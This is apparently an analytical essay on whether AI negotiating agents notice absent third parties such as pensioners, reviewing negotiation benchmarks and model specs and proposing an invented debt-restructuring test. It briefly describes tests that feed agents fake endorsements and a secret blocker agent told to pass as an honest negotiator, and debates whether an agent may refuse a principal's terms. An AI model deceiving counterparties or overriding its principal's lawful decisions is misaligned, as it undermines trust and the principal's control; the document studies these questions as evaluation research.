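Suppose a tenant has three secrets: a budget with weight 3, a moving deadline with weight 2 and a weak credit history with weight 1. An agent that gives away only the budget has a leakage of 3/6, or 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's leakage averaged 11 percent and GPT-5.5's averaged 19 percent. In the manipulation tests, the agent must choose the option that the genuine evidence supports, despite added material such as fake endorsements. Opus did so 88 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 84 percent.

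None of the three benchmarks scores financial harm to people outside the deal, so an agent could get a perfect score on all three and still push $300 million of losses onto pensioners. PrincipalBench comes closest, because an agent fails if it reveals confidential facts about a third party, such as the names of witnesses. Huang and colleagues write that the welfare of third parties takes precedence over loyalty, but they do not test this and leave out cases where the law requires disclosure.

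Training an agent for loyalty might even make it more likely to overlook pensioners. Li and Shi's loyalty prompt describes the counterparty as an unverifiable stranger whose credentials and urgency are negotiating tactics. Huang and colleagues reward decisions that rest on evidence the principal has authorised, whether or not other claims are true. If the fund's lawyer warned that a 30 percent haircut would push elderly members into poverty, an agent with this training might dismiss the warning as pressure. The agent would sometimes be right, but the warning could also be the only mention of the pensioners it receives. Neither team tested whether loyalty training makes agents dismiss such warnings.

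### The loyal advocate

There are serious arguments for three positions on what the agent should do about such a warning. The first is that the agent should serve its principal as well as it can within the law and leave other people's interests to others. Legislatures set limits on contracts, judges review class settlements, and trustees look after pensioners. An opposing agent that also tried to look after the pensioners would be doing the trustees' job with much less information, and would get a worse deal for its own principal. The fund's agent would probably not do the same for the government's taxpayers.

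The principal might also never find out. People in Anthropic's *Project Deal* did not notice when a weaker model had got them worse prices, and a finance ministry might not notice that its agent had settled for a 25 percent haircut to protect foreign pensioners when it could have got 30. On a $1 billion bond, the difference is $50 million that the government could have spent on clinics. The agent would have put foreign pensions ahead of clinics without being accountable to anyone, whereas ministers who made that choice would have to answer to voters.

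A sympathetic agent is also easy to exploit. Any fund can claim to represent widows, including a hedge fund that bought the bonds at 35 cents on the dollar. In the car negotiations described earlier, sellers who knew the buyer's priorities tended to make concessions and get little in return.

A debtor state's agent would seek the deepest haircut that creditors will accept and the law allows. It would consider pensioners only if they affected the chance of a deal.

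Class counsel owe their loyalty to the class, even when a quick fee would serve their own interest. They have no authority to trade members' money for a larger fee, so they can't give that authority to an agent that negotiates for them. A loyal agent would press for payments to members, including those who are unlikely to file a claim. It would owe nothing to people outside the class, such as authors whose books were not on the list in *Bartz*.

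### Limited loyalty

Human professionals rarely owe their clients unlimited loyalty. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's secret to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a similar limit for AI agents, under which users could steer an agent but not make it harm others severely or permanently, or stop other people's agents from achieving their goals.

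Human negotiators sometimes protect people the law does not, because they are reluctant to harm them. An official who has to sign away the pensions of eighty-year-olds may look for another way, out of conscience or fear for their reputation. Replacing that official with an agent that has no such reluctance would remove an informal protection that lawmakers had never needed to write into law. One system could also conduct thousands of negotiations at once, so a flaw in its conduct would affect far more of them than one person's would. Since the limit on the agent's loyalty applies only to serious harm, the principal keeps nearly all the benefit of a loyal agent.

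Under this position, the debtor state's agent could still ask for a 30 percent haircut. But if the new bonds matured in twenty years, the agent would warn the ministry about the oldest members and suggest paying some of the money sooner. It would refuse to continue only if the ministry insisted on terms that the agent expected to ruin people.

An agent for class counsel in the asbestos case would object to trading inflation protection for higher payments now, because the trade would hurt people who fell ill later.

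The position has a loophole if it forbids only harm that an agent causes knowingly. An agent that never thinks of the pensioners can't knowingly harm them, so its error of omission would excuse the harm. Closing the loophole requires a duty to make reasonable inquiries, but it is hard to say how much an agent should investigate when the answer may be in the fund's private records.

"Serious" is also hard to define for financial losses. The bar association's exception for financial harm covers only losses from a crime or fraud that the client used the lawyer's services to further. An agent with the same limit could ignore even a ruinous haircut if it was lawful.

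### Terms that everyone affected would accept

Contractualism is a family of theories that base fair rules on agreement. In the version Levine and colleagues use, people join an agreement freely, without being deceived, manipulated or coerced, because each expects to be better off than with their best outside option. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and negotiate. That is usually impossible, so an AI system would approximate the result by using simple rules in ordinary cases and simulating the negotiation in harder ones.

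The main attraction is that no party can impose its will on the others. AI systems may also get closer to the ideal than people can. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. The rule is a rough substitute for asking the neighbours. If all of them have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, an agent that knows this can recognise a justified exception. Similarly, an agent might work out terms for groups of pensioners that human negotiators never had time to consider.

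Levine and colleagues measure mutual benefit with the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's gains over the outcome without cooperation:

∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*)

Here Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) is person *i*'s gain from arrangement *x*. Applied to the plans from Ali's voting game, the formula gives:

| Plan | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's request | 10 | 16 | 18 | 2,880 |
| Other compromise | 16 | 5 | 8 | 640 |
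| Proposer's favourite | 36 | −9 | 29 | Excluded, because B loses |

The proposer's favourite had the highest total, but a contractualist would rule it out and choose B's request.

The result depends heavily on who counts as a party. Suppose a deal creates $100 million for a government and a fund to share, and each extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. With two parties, the product of their gains is highest when each gets $50 million. If retirees and younger members count as separate parties, each of the three gets a third, and the government's share falls to $33 million. If all 50,000 members count individually, the government gets about $2,000. But if its 20 million citizens count individually too, the citizens together get 99.75 percent of the money. An agent can't use the formula until someone has decided whom to count, and treating a varied group as one party would change the result.

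A contractualist agent for a debtor state would look for terms that leave pensioners, small bondholders and the state's citizens better off than no deal would. It might accept a smaller haircut than it could force through. An agent for class counsel would seek separate negotiators for sick and healthy class members, and favor automatic payments over a claims process that most members never use.

Agreements based on mutual benefit can still be unfair to people with poor alternatives. A customer with a $10 claim can't realistically sue alone, so even a one-cent settlement leaves them better off. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the terms. The customer could reasonably reject one cent if the company could easily pay more.

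A contractualist could also endorse loyal advocates. People who expect many negotiations to affect them might agree to let every side have a loyal advocate, as long as everyone had a competent representative and a court could stop abuses.

### Does anyone else speak for them?

If the fund's trustees understand what different members need, and the members can replace them, a government's agent can bargain hard without much risk to the pensioners, and trying to protect them as well would add little. The disagreement matters most when the trustees lack that understanding or the members can't replace them.

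The quality of real representation varies a great deal. Ethiopia's bondholder committee negotiated a price that small holders will get too, although its members also receive a fee. In *Amchem*, nobody had the job of bargaining for the healthy class members alone. Sri Lanka's workers were in an even weaker position because the state that owed them money also managed their retirement fund, so an advocate for the state could not reasonably assume that someone independent was looking after the workers.

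A defender of the loyal advocate would say that these people need better representatives, and that the other side's agent is a poor substitute because it has no mandate from them and they can't dismiss it. That is a strong argument for separate subclasses and independent trustees, but it is weaker for people whose deal will close before anyone makes those changes. The agent may also be unable to tell from a signature whether the representative did its job.

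### When it pays to notice outsiders

Even a completely loyal agent has reasons to know who bears the losses. A diligent one would warn its principal about people who could block or delay a deal. Suppose a government would save $20 million by ignoring the pensioners, but protests or lawsuits could cause a delay that costs it $100 million. Ignoring them saves money on average only if the chance of a delay is below 20 percent.

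Some past cases support such caution, including Argentina's costly settlement with the Italian holdouts, the strike threat in Ghana and the collapse of the *Amchem* deal. In Sri Lanka and in *Bartz*, however, protests and objections did not stop the deals. None of these cases shows what would have happened if the negotiators had considered the absent people earlier.

Self-interest therefore gives an agent most reason to accommodate people who can still cause trouble. It gives the agent reason to protect powerless people only when the principal loses nothing by it, as when each member of a class can choose between cash and medical monitoring. Under all three positions, the agent should look for such terms. The positions differ on what the agent owes people who can't obstruct the deal and whose protection would cost the principal money.

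### Developers' published rules

AI companies set some of an agent's priorities before any principal uses it. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

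Two of the other values apply to outsiders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected. The older OpenAI *Model Spec* (2025) already included the goal of preventing serious harm "to users or others". These principles could cover the pensioners behind a fund if the agent can foresee their loss, but they don't specify how to weigh that loss against the principal's gain.

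OpenAI has also explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If models decided which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, the company would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. This reasoning resembles the loyal advocate's argument about who should choose between clinics and pensions.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in detail and points out that users can now explicitly override the principle on controlling and communicating side effects. He regrets the change, although he reports an assessment from Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Under the new version, a model should also raise consequences that the user may have overlooked, then let the user decide. An agent following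 these rules would presumably tell a finance ministry that a haircut will fall on pensioners, then carry out the ministry's decision unless it crossed a legal or safety limit.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. An agent that relies on character may respond better to a loss that no rule covers. But a finance ministry would find it harder to predict how much of the ministry's money the agent would give up to prevent that loss.

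## How could one test whether an agent sees who bears the losses?

A developer's rule about side effects protects people outside the negotiation only if the agent notices them. Researchers who test negotiating agents rarely check whether it does, because they mostly score the negotiating parties.

Recent tests cover a wide range of settings. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents bargain over a price with a simulated opponent. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns climate position papers into a game, and in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), the same five parties meet repeatedly. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) simulates talks modelled on a US practice in which an agency asks affected parties to negotiate a new rule. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*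 (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compares agents' deals with the best ones theory allows. An older economics experiment, *On the Impact of Quotas and Decision Rules in Ultimatum Collective Bargaining* (Feicht, Grimm and colleagues, 2015), used people instead of models.

| Test | Who negotiates | Absent people whose outcome counts | Division within a party | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
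| TERMS-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues | A buyer and a seller | None | None | The agent's gain, its beliefs about the opponent, broken rules |
| Liu | An agent with a principal, and a counterparty | None | None | Duties to the principal |
| Li and Shi | An agent with a principal, and a counterparty | Only people with secrets to protect | None | Leaks and needless refusals |
| Albayaydh and Zhao | Small groups of agents | None | None | Total value, and each party's result against no deal |
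| Abdelnabi and colleagues, repeated by Carrasco Pollo and colleagues | Six parties | None | None | Parties above their minimum; the repeat adds the lowest score |
| Ali | Three representatives | Three constituencies | None, one payoff each | Votes, and results below the fallback |
| Sarker and colleagues | Five parties, one a secret blocker | None | None | Agreements, gains and trust |
| Benac and colleagues | 22 countries | None | None | Total gain over no negotiation |
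| *Diversity Without Fidelity* | Parties with conflicting mandates, and an authority | None | A divided industry in one scenario | How the talks end |
| Feicht and colleagues | A proposer and a committee of three people | A whole group, in half of the versions | None, equal shares within a group | Each group's share |

Only the experiment with people includes a group that has its own interests and no voice. The runs with a divided industry come closest to including a varied constituency, but their outcomes are labelled only as compromise, consensus or a decision by the authority, which doesn't show which part of the industry lost.

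### A game made from position papers

Benac and colleagues wanted a game closer to real diplomacy, where countries reach agreement through many small deals. They used position papers from an exercise in which participants played countries in a climate negotiation. The "real negotiation data" in the paper's title therefore come from realistic role-play, not from government documents.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned the papers into a game in six steps:

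1. It extracted the outcomes that each country most wanted or most wanted to avoid.
2. It combined different wordings of the same outcome into one shared list of goals, and kept a goal only if a paper explicitly supported it.
3. It rated each country's stance on every goal, from strong support to strong opposition.
4. It listed the actions each country could take, such as financing a package.
5. It matched the actions to the goals they would advance.
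6. It decided which goals were all-or-nothing.

The resulting games have 22 players, 45 goals and about 200 rounds. In each round one country picks a partner and offers a package of commitments by both. Accepted commitments are permanent. Country *n*'s payoff at the end is

*r*ₙ = Σ *G*₍g,n₎ × *S*₍g₎,

where *G* is how much the country values goal *g*, and *S* is how far the commitments achieve it, from 0 to 1. If a goal needs four commitments and the countries have made three, *S* is 0.75. A country that values the goal at 20 gets 15 points, and one that values it at −8 loses 6. If the goal is all-or-nothing, both get zero until someone makes the fourth commitment.

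Benac and colleagues tested planning programs, not language models, in these games. The programs differed in how they predicted the rest of the game would go, and each was scored by the total gain over a baseline in which every country acts alone. On five climate games, a program that predicted others would carry out credible threats gained 26.6 points, while one that considered only immediate payoffs gained 18.9. A program that assumed the rest of the game would go entirely in its favor, and so mainly avoided harm, scored 82.7 points below the baseline, though with a standard error of 51. The ranking changed in artificial games with other payoffs, and no program was best everywhere.

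A total score can hide one party's loss. If 21 countries gain 2 points each and one loses 15, the total is 27, about the same as the best program's average. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added the lowest party's score as a measure in the six-party games to catch models that sacrifice one player to raise the total.

Converting the papers into a game can also create the errors that a test should detect. If no country's paper mentions fishing villages, the game has no goal for them, and even a perfect negotiator would ignore them. Each country also has a single rating for each goal, which merges the interests of its coal miners and its farmers. Anyone who built a debt game this way from the statements of a ministry and a creditor committee would probably leave out the pensioners. The list of affected groups has to come from other sources, such as fund accounts or household surveys.

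The list of goals also varied when Benac and colleagues ran the conversion five times on the same papers. The average similarity between runs was 0.79 for goals and 0.96 for actions, on a scale where 1 means the same labels. A person would have to check any such game before using it to judge an agent.

A test about absent people could borrow the "poison pill" from the artificial games. In a poison pill, one country offers another a joint project worth 30 points to each, bundled with a concession in which the proposer gains 10 points and the partner loses 25. A short-sighted partner accepts because it still gains 5 points overall, although it could have had the project later without the concession. A tester could keep the bundle but move the 25-point loss to the partner's pensioners. The partner's own sheet would then show a gain of 30, and the agent would have to look beyond the sheet to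 find the loss.

### Knowing about the blocker and losing anyway

Sarker and colleagues tested whether agents act on what they have learned about one another. Five parties negotiate a project: the company SkyDrop, City Transport, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety body. They must settle five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. In the main setting, only 8 to 10 of these meet the minimum requirements of all four honest parties. The aviation body secretly wants the talks to fail but has to sound like an ordinary negotiator.

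A deal needs four of the five votes, so the honest parties can pass one without the blocker. The agents play 20 games in a row, each with up to 15 rounds. After each game, every agent gives each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. It carries only these scores into the next game.

The agents quickly identified the blocker. By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents trusted it least in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method. But having the scores didn't significantly raise the share of games that ended in a deal.

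Sarker and colleagues then gave agents the scores from earlier runs, together with an instruction on how to use them when proposing and voting. The table has the results for Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in a second setting with only one hard bargainer:

| How the agents produced the scores | Deals with scores only | Deals with the same scores and an instruction |
|---|---|---|
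| Counting good and bad conduct, with a formula for trust | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Five fixed criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| The agent's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The researchers define the trust-agreement gap as the best agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores, under any instruction, minus its actual rate. Nobody can try every instruction, so the improvement under any one instruction is a lower bound on the gap. For the counting method, this bound is 66.0 − 35.5 = 30.5 percentage points.

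Some of that improvement may have little to do with trust. When the instruction came with a score of 0.5 for everyone, the agents agreed in 49.0 percent of games. With random scores, they agreed in 55.5 percent. They agreed more often with the real scores than with either, but the margin over random scores is much smaller than 30 points.

The agents' private reasoning shows where deals failed. In the main setting, most failures were near misses in which one honest hard bargainer rejected an acceptable offer along with the blocker, making two rejections. This happened in about 90 percent of the failed games in which agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had trust scores. The hard bargainer usually distrusted the blocker, but it recognised in only 0.8 percent of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome. Gemini's trust scores were more accurate than the other model's, but its agents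 mostly disregarded them.

An agent could correctly record a list of pensioners' losses and then bargain as if the list did not exist. A tester can distinguish this failure from ignorance by giving the agent the same information again with a new instruction.

Parties sometimes voted for deals they did not gain from. In baseline games without trust scores, GPT-5.4 Mini with its reasoning switched off reached agreements 99.5 percent of the time, but its rate of agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum was 67.8 percent. Sarker and colleagues focused on other models partly for this reason. A test of absent people's losses would need to compute those losses from the deal instead of inferring them from the representatives' votes.

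### An opponent whose behaviour is known

When two language models bargain badly, it's hard to tell which one is at fault. TERMS-Bench replaces the opponent with a program. At the start of each price negotiation, the program draws a hidden limit, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed rules then determine how likely it is to accept an offer, walk away or make a counteroffer. If it plays the seller, its next price is roughly

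next price = last price − λ × (last price − limit),

plus some random noise, where λ depends on its urgency, its stance and the other side's concessions. A seller that last asked for $100, has a limit of $60 and concedes at a rate of 0.25 will ask for about $90. Only after the program has chosen its move does GPT-5.2 write the accompanying message, which cannot change the price.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on the same 1,800 negotiations. All but the weakest, GPT-4o mini, nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the available surplus they captured. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69 percent. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal in 99.9 percent of the feasible cases but captured 52 percent of the surplus.

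The agents also reported what they believed about the opponent after each round. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of all 13 models and captured only 60 percent. To find out where value was lost, the researchers repeated negotiations with more information. An agent could work unaided, receive the exact probabilities of the opponent's possible types, or learn the actual type. The distance from the unaided result to a near-optimal computer strategy then has three parts:

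gap = (with probabilities − unaided) + (with actual type − with probabilities) + (optimal − with actual type)

The middle part measures how much an agent would gain if the remaining uncertainty were removed, and the last measures what it fails to do even when it knows everything. For Claude Opus 4.6, the three parts made up 18, 53 and 29 percent of the gap. For GPT-4o mini, 98 percent of the gap remained after it learned the opponent's type, so better information hardly helped.

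Every model also did worse, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus, when the opponent's messages contained informative hints about its stance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much. In a test about pensioners, tone alone could change the offers if one version of the documents had a moving sentence where another had a dry one.

### One debt described in three ways

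The following design is a new proposal, with invented numbers, and nobody has run it. A language-model agent negotiates for the finance ministry of a fictional country that needs $100 million of relief on one bond. Hedge funds hold 60 percent of the bond and a bank holds 40 percent, partly for other people:

| Who finally bears the loss | Through the hedge funds | Through the bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
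| Pension members | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Households | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Hedge funds, with their own capital | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| The bank itself | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

The economics never change. The only difference between versions is how the documents present the losers:

- As named parties. The list of creditors on the first page has a separate line for pension members and another for households, with their shares.
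- Behind a representative. The first page lists the hedge funds and the bank, and gives the shares they hold for pension members and households.
- In an annex. The first page lists only the hedge funds and the bank, and a table in the annex has the rest.

In all three versions of the proposed test, one adviser speaks for all the creditors, and pension members never send a message. The adviser is a program with fixed limits, as in TERMS-Bench. Liu's benchmark is a useful model for controlling the prompts, because the agent's opening prompt is byte-for-byte identical whichever tactic the counterparty will use. Here, only the passage about who bears the losses would differ between versions, and its tone would stay neutral.

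The agent should have at least two deals to choose from that save the ministry exactly $100 million. One gives everyone bonds that mature in twenty years, which leaves older pension members worse off than if they waited for a court to decide. The other gives pension members the option of shorter bonds with the same present value, while the hedge funds take longer ones, and leaves nobody worse off than if they waited. Since both deals save the ministry the same amount, loyalty to the ministry can't justify choosing the first, so the result doesn't depend on how much an agent owes to outsiders.

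Each run has three stages. Before bargaining, the agent answers the question "Who loses from this deal, and how much?", and its answer is called the ledger. It then negotiates for up to ten rounds. Afterwards, the researchers compare the ledger with the final deal and with the reasons the agent gave for its offers. They also ask the agent what share of the bond belongs to pension members, to check that it can find the number in the annex when someone points to it.

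If the agent's picture depended only on the facts, all three versions would lead to the same ledgers and deals. Suppose the researchers run 100 scenarios, and in 30 of them the annex version ends in a harmful exclusion while the named version doesn't. The reverse happens in 5. Hiding the losers in an annex then raises harmful exclusion by 25 percentage points. The usual margin of error for paired results is

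1.96 × √(35 − 25²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.105,

or about 10.5 points either way, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### Scoring the ledger

Let *s*ᵢ be the true share of the loss that group *i* bears, and *t*ᵢ the share in the agent's ledger. Each set of shares adds up to 1.

Loss-weighted recall measures omission. It adds up the true shares of all the groups that the agent named:

recall = Σ *s*ᵢ, over the groups in the ledger.

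Weighting each party by its loss prevents an agent from scoring well if it names ten minor parties but misses the one that bears half of the total loss.

Incidence error measures misplaced loss:

error = ½ Σ |*t*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Without the factor of one half, every misplaced dollar would count twice, once where it is missing and once where it doesn't belong.

Suppose one agent simply copies the list of bondholders, and another names everyone but underestimates what passes through to them:

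| | True share | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension members | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Households | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Hedge funds | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Bank | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Loss-weighted recall | | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Incidence error | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The first agent named only the hedge funds and the bank, which bear 20 and 10 percent of the loss, so its recall is 0.3. Its incidence error is ½ × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.7, so it assigned $70 million of the $100 million loss to the wrong parties. The second agent misplaces $50 million, but its recall is perfect, so a test that only counted names would give it full marks.

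To test for merging, the researchers need to know how much the agent thinks people within a group differ. The spread ratio divides the standard deviation in the agent's account by the true standard deviation. Suppose half of the pension members could wait two years for their money and half could wait ten, so the average is six years and the standard deviation is four. An agent that says all of them could wait six years has merged them completely, and its ratio is 0. If it instead says the older half could wait five years and the younger half seven, the standard deviation in its account is one year and the ratio is 0.25. A ratio above 1 means the agent exaggerates the differences, as some models do when they play personas.

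An agent that got the groups the wrong way round, with the older members waiting ten years and the younger ones two, would still get a perfect ratio of 1. The researchers should therefore also check that the agent ranks the subgroups correctly.

Harmful exclusion concerns the deal itself, and the proposed test would check for it among absent groups and among subgroups such as older pension members. The researchers have to fix the list of groups in advance because the result depends on how they divide people. If they split people finely enough, almost any large deal leaves somebody worse off, and if they use one average for all pension members, it can hide a loss to the oldest. Alongside the yes-or-no result, they should report how far each group falls below its fallback and how many people are in it.

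### Telling ignorance from indifference

A bad deal with a bad ledger has a different explanation from a bad deal with a good one. When protecting pension members costs the ministry nothing, the likely patterns are:

| | Ledger | Deal | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seeing | Omits pension members or misplaces their loss | Harms them | Never mention them |
| Seeing and not using | Accurate | Harms them | Treat their loss as important, but the offers don't follow |
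| Seeing and not caring | Accurate | Spares them only by chance | Dismiss their loss or ignore it |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart from one run. An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence, because a model can write a considerate sentence that has no influence on its offer. Further runs with more help, in the style of TERMS-Bench and the trust study, would give a firmer answer. Suppose the rate of harmful exclusion changes as follows:

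| What the agent gets | Deals with a harmful exclusion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 60% |
| The correct ledger as well | 25% |
| Also a statement that the ministry wants to avoid needless harm | 20% |
| Also a method: compare every offer with the ledger before sending it | 5% |

In this invented case, the agent fails mostly because it doesn't see who bears the losses, since the correct ledger alone removes 35 points. Stating the ministry's wish removes another 5, which suggests that few failures came from indifference. The method removes 15 more, so the agent often had the information and the goal but didn't combine them. The last 5 percent may come from poor bargaining. If the failure rate had fallen from 60 percent to 10 only after the ministry stated its wish, indifference would be the better explanation. The order of the steps can affect how much each seems to contribute, so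 the researchers should also try the method without the stated wish.

The researchers could then vary how much money the ministry must give up to protect pension members. If the deal that spares the members saves the ministry $99 million, $95 million or $80 million instead of $100 million, the researchers can observe where the agent stops choosing it. A ministry could use the result to understand what it was delegating, even though this part of the test has no correct answer. A loyal advocate would refuse to give up even $1 million without permission, while someone who favours limited loyalty might want the agent to raise the issue with the ministry.

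### Disputed losses and famous cases

The measures depend on knowing the true share of the loss that each group bears, and economists often disagree about those shares. When a bank takes a loss, its shareholders may bear it, or the bank may pass some of it to borrowers through higher interest rates. An employer may or may not make up a pension fund's deficit.

In fictional cases, the documents can specify who bears the losses, for instance by stating that the fund cuts all pensions equally and that no employer covers its shortfall. For real cases, the researchers could accept a range of answers and measure the distance to the nearest one. Suppose pension members and their employer together bear half the total loss, and experts agree that the members' share is between 30 and 50 percent of the total. An agent that assigns 35 percent to the members and 15 percent to the employer would have no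 error. This makes the test more lenient, but the agent that gave pension members nothing would still be wrong by at least 30 points. If the ranking of two models depended on which expert's figures the researchers used, they could not conclude that either model was better.

Real cases, such as Sri Lanka's restructuring and the asbestos settlement in *Amchem*, would make good test material because they went wrong in different ways, but they also appear in models' training data. An agent that says Italian households lost money on Argentine bonds may be reproducing a newspaper article rather than working out who bears the losses.

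Reversing the facts of a known case can show whether an agent reads the documents or relies on memory. In one version of the Argentine case, households hold the bonds, and in another, banks bought them for themselves and households hold none. An agent that relies on memory will report households both times instead of changing its ledger to match the documents. This is a better check than changing the names, since a strong model may still recognise the story. Cases that happened after a model's training ended, such as Ethiopia's bond exchange, are also useful, but only until developers train the next model.

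Results from a narrow set of cases may not carry over to other cases. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed from one six-party game to another, and that all five of the original games were about construction projects. A test that used only bonds might be a poor guide to how an agent would handle class actions.

Scoring mistakes can be as large as the effects being measured. Albayaydh and Zhao first underestimated how often agents reached a deal in free conversation, because their software missed some agreements. An audit corrected the rate to about 97 percent. Li and Shi had two language models judge whether a training method reduced harm. Harm fell significantly, from 47.8 to 39.2 percent, in one model's scores, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 percent in the other's. A program can compute recall and incidence error once the agent has filled in a form with names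 and shares. Judging the agent's reasons takes interpretation, so more than one judge should score them, and people should check a sample.

### A question that changes the answer

An agent that has just written a ledger of who loses will probably think about those people when it bargains, so the ledger would improve the behavior it is supposed to measure.

To keep the question from affecting the negotiation, the researchers can copy the agent after it has read the documents, ask the copy the question, and let the original bargain. This would be impossible with people. Models answer with some randomness, so the researchers should question several copies and run several negotiations from the same starting point. A third set of agents would answer the question and then bargain. If their deals harm fewer people than those of the agents that were not asked, the difference is the effect of asking.

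The copy's answer shows what the agent can work out when asked, but not that the original was considering pension members when it made its offers. To test that, the researchers could change the pension members' share of the loss without asking the agent about it. In one version, pension members bear 50 percent of the loss, and in another they bear 5 percent and the hedge funds bear the rest. If the agent chooses the same terms at the same rate in both, even when protection is free, the pension members had no detectable influence on its conduct. An agent could fail this check even if its copies fill in their ledgers perfectly, and many such results would be strong evidence that it sees the losses but doesn't act on them.

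### People as a benchmark

A test would need human results for comparison to show whether an agent's errors were unusual. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking*, human negotiators commonly look for benefits to those at the table and overlook the effects on everyone else. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School calls this habit "parasitic value creation."

Feicht and colleagues measured something close to this with 686 participants. One person proposed how to divide 100 euros between herself and two groups of three, and members of the same group had to get equal amounts. A committee of three accepted or rejected the proposal, and a rejection left all seven people with nothing. In some versions both groups had members on the committee, and in others only one did.

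A group generally needed a seat to get a significant share. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a five-minute online chat between the proposer and the committee. Every proposal passed, and proposers kept less. When both groups had a veto, proposers divided the money almost evenly, keeping 16 percent and giving each of the others 14 percent. But the extra money went only to people in the chat, so a group without a seat, which took no part in it, gained nothing.

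The participants knew exactly what the absent group would receive, so ignorance can't explain their conduct. The committee members didn't protect the others either. In an earlier three-person experiment that Feicht and colleagues review, researchers could not attribute any rejection to the low share of a person without a vote.

This experiment would be easy to repeat with language models in all seven roles. Researchers could first use the original rules, which would show whether agents treat a visible but powerless group better or worse than people do. They could then mention the absent group only in an annex to see how much of its share depends on visibility. The original experiment had only 8 or 9 groups per version with the chat, so a precise comparison would need more human participants.

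For the debt scenario, the right comparison would be experienced negotiators who work from the same documents and whose pay depends on the ministry's result. Researchers can't copy a person, so they would have to assign people at random to the three versions and ask only half of them for a ledger. This would require many more negotiations, and specialists in sovereign debt are scarce and expensive. Business students could make up most of the participants, with a smaller group of professionals to check whether experience matters.

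People would also have to judge some of the deals, and their verdicts could depend on whether they see a deal alone or beside another. The Program on Negotiation describes an experiment based on the drug company Merck, which sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm that then raised their prices at least tenfold. Participants who read about only one kind of price rise were more forgiving when it came indirectly, through a sale, than when the original company raised the price itself, even though the indirect rise was much larger. Participants who could compare the two cases recognised the problem with the indirect one. Judges who see only a deal in which a fund passes its loss to pensioners might accept it, so they should also see a deal that takes the same money from the pensioners directly.

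## What would keep absent stakeholders in view?

A test can show that an agent overlooks pensioners, but someone still has to change the agent, the negotiation or the rules around it. Researchers and lawyers have suggested four kinds of remedy, mostly with other problems in mind:

| Remedy | What people have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Having the agent name and voice absent people | A tool in a student assembly, and a prompt on invented dilemmas | Use in a negotiation |
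| A neutral model between the parties | An experiment with 344 people | Protection for anyone outside the deal |
| A platform for scattered creditors | Some of the separate tools | The platform itself |
| AI for class members and judges | A survey of mock class members, and a company that filed claims with AI | Consulting a real class, and AI checks on settlements |

### Voices for absent people

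The easiest remedy is to have the agent name the people a deal affects and speak for them before it bargains. In Ali's voting games, a count of the constituencies that would gain under each plan changed many of the offers, but Ali had already listed the constituencies, whereas a negotiating agent would have to identify them itself.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that does this for group discussions. They tried it in a three-day student assembly on how a university should cut its emissions. The 19 delegates were volunteers who already cared about sustainability, and no university staff or local residents took part. In groups of four or five, the delegates spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed what they said. They then used it for another half hour:

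1. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the transcript and invented three people whose perspectives were missing, each with a job, an income, a political leaning and a life story. At least one had to have little interest in sustainability.
2. The delegates chose one of the three. The model wrote what that person would agree with, disagree with and find missing from the conversation.
3. The facilitator could have the model write a question that the person might ask the experts.

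The invented people were often maintenance staff or owners of small local businesses. One delegate concluded that a business owner called Tony cared about the climate but couldn't afford to act on it. Delegates strongly agreed that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives, and some groups adopted versions of its questions about costs for small businesses.

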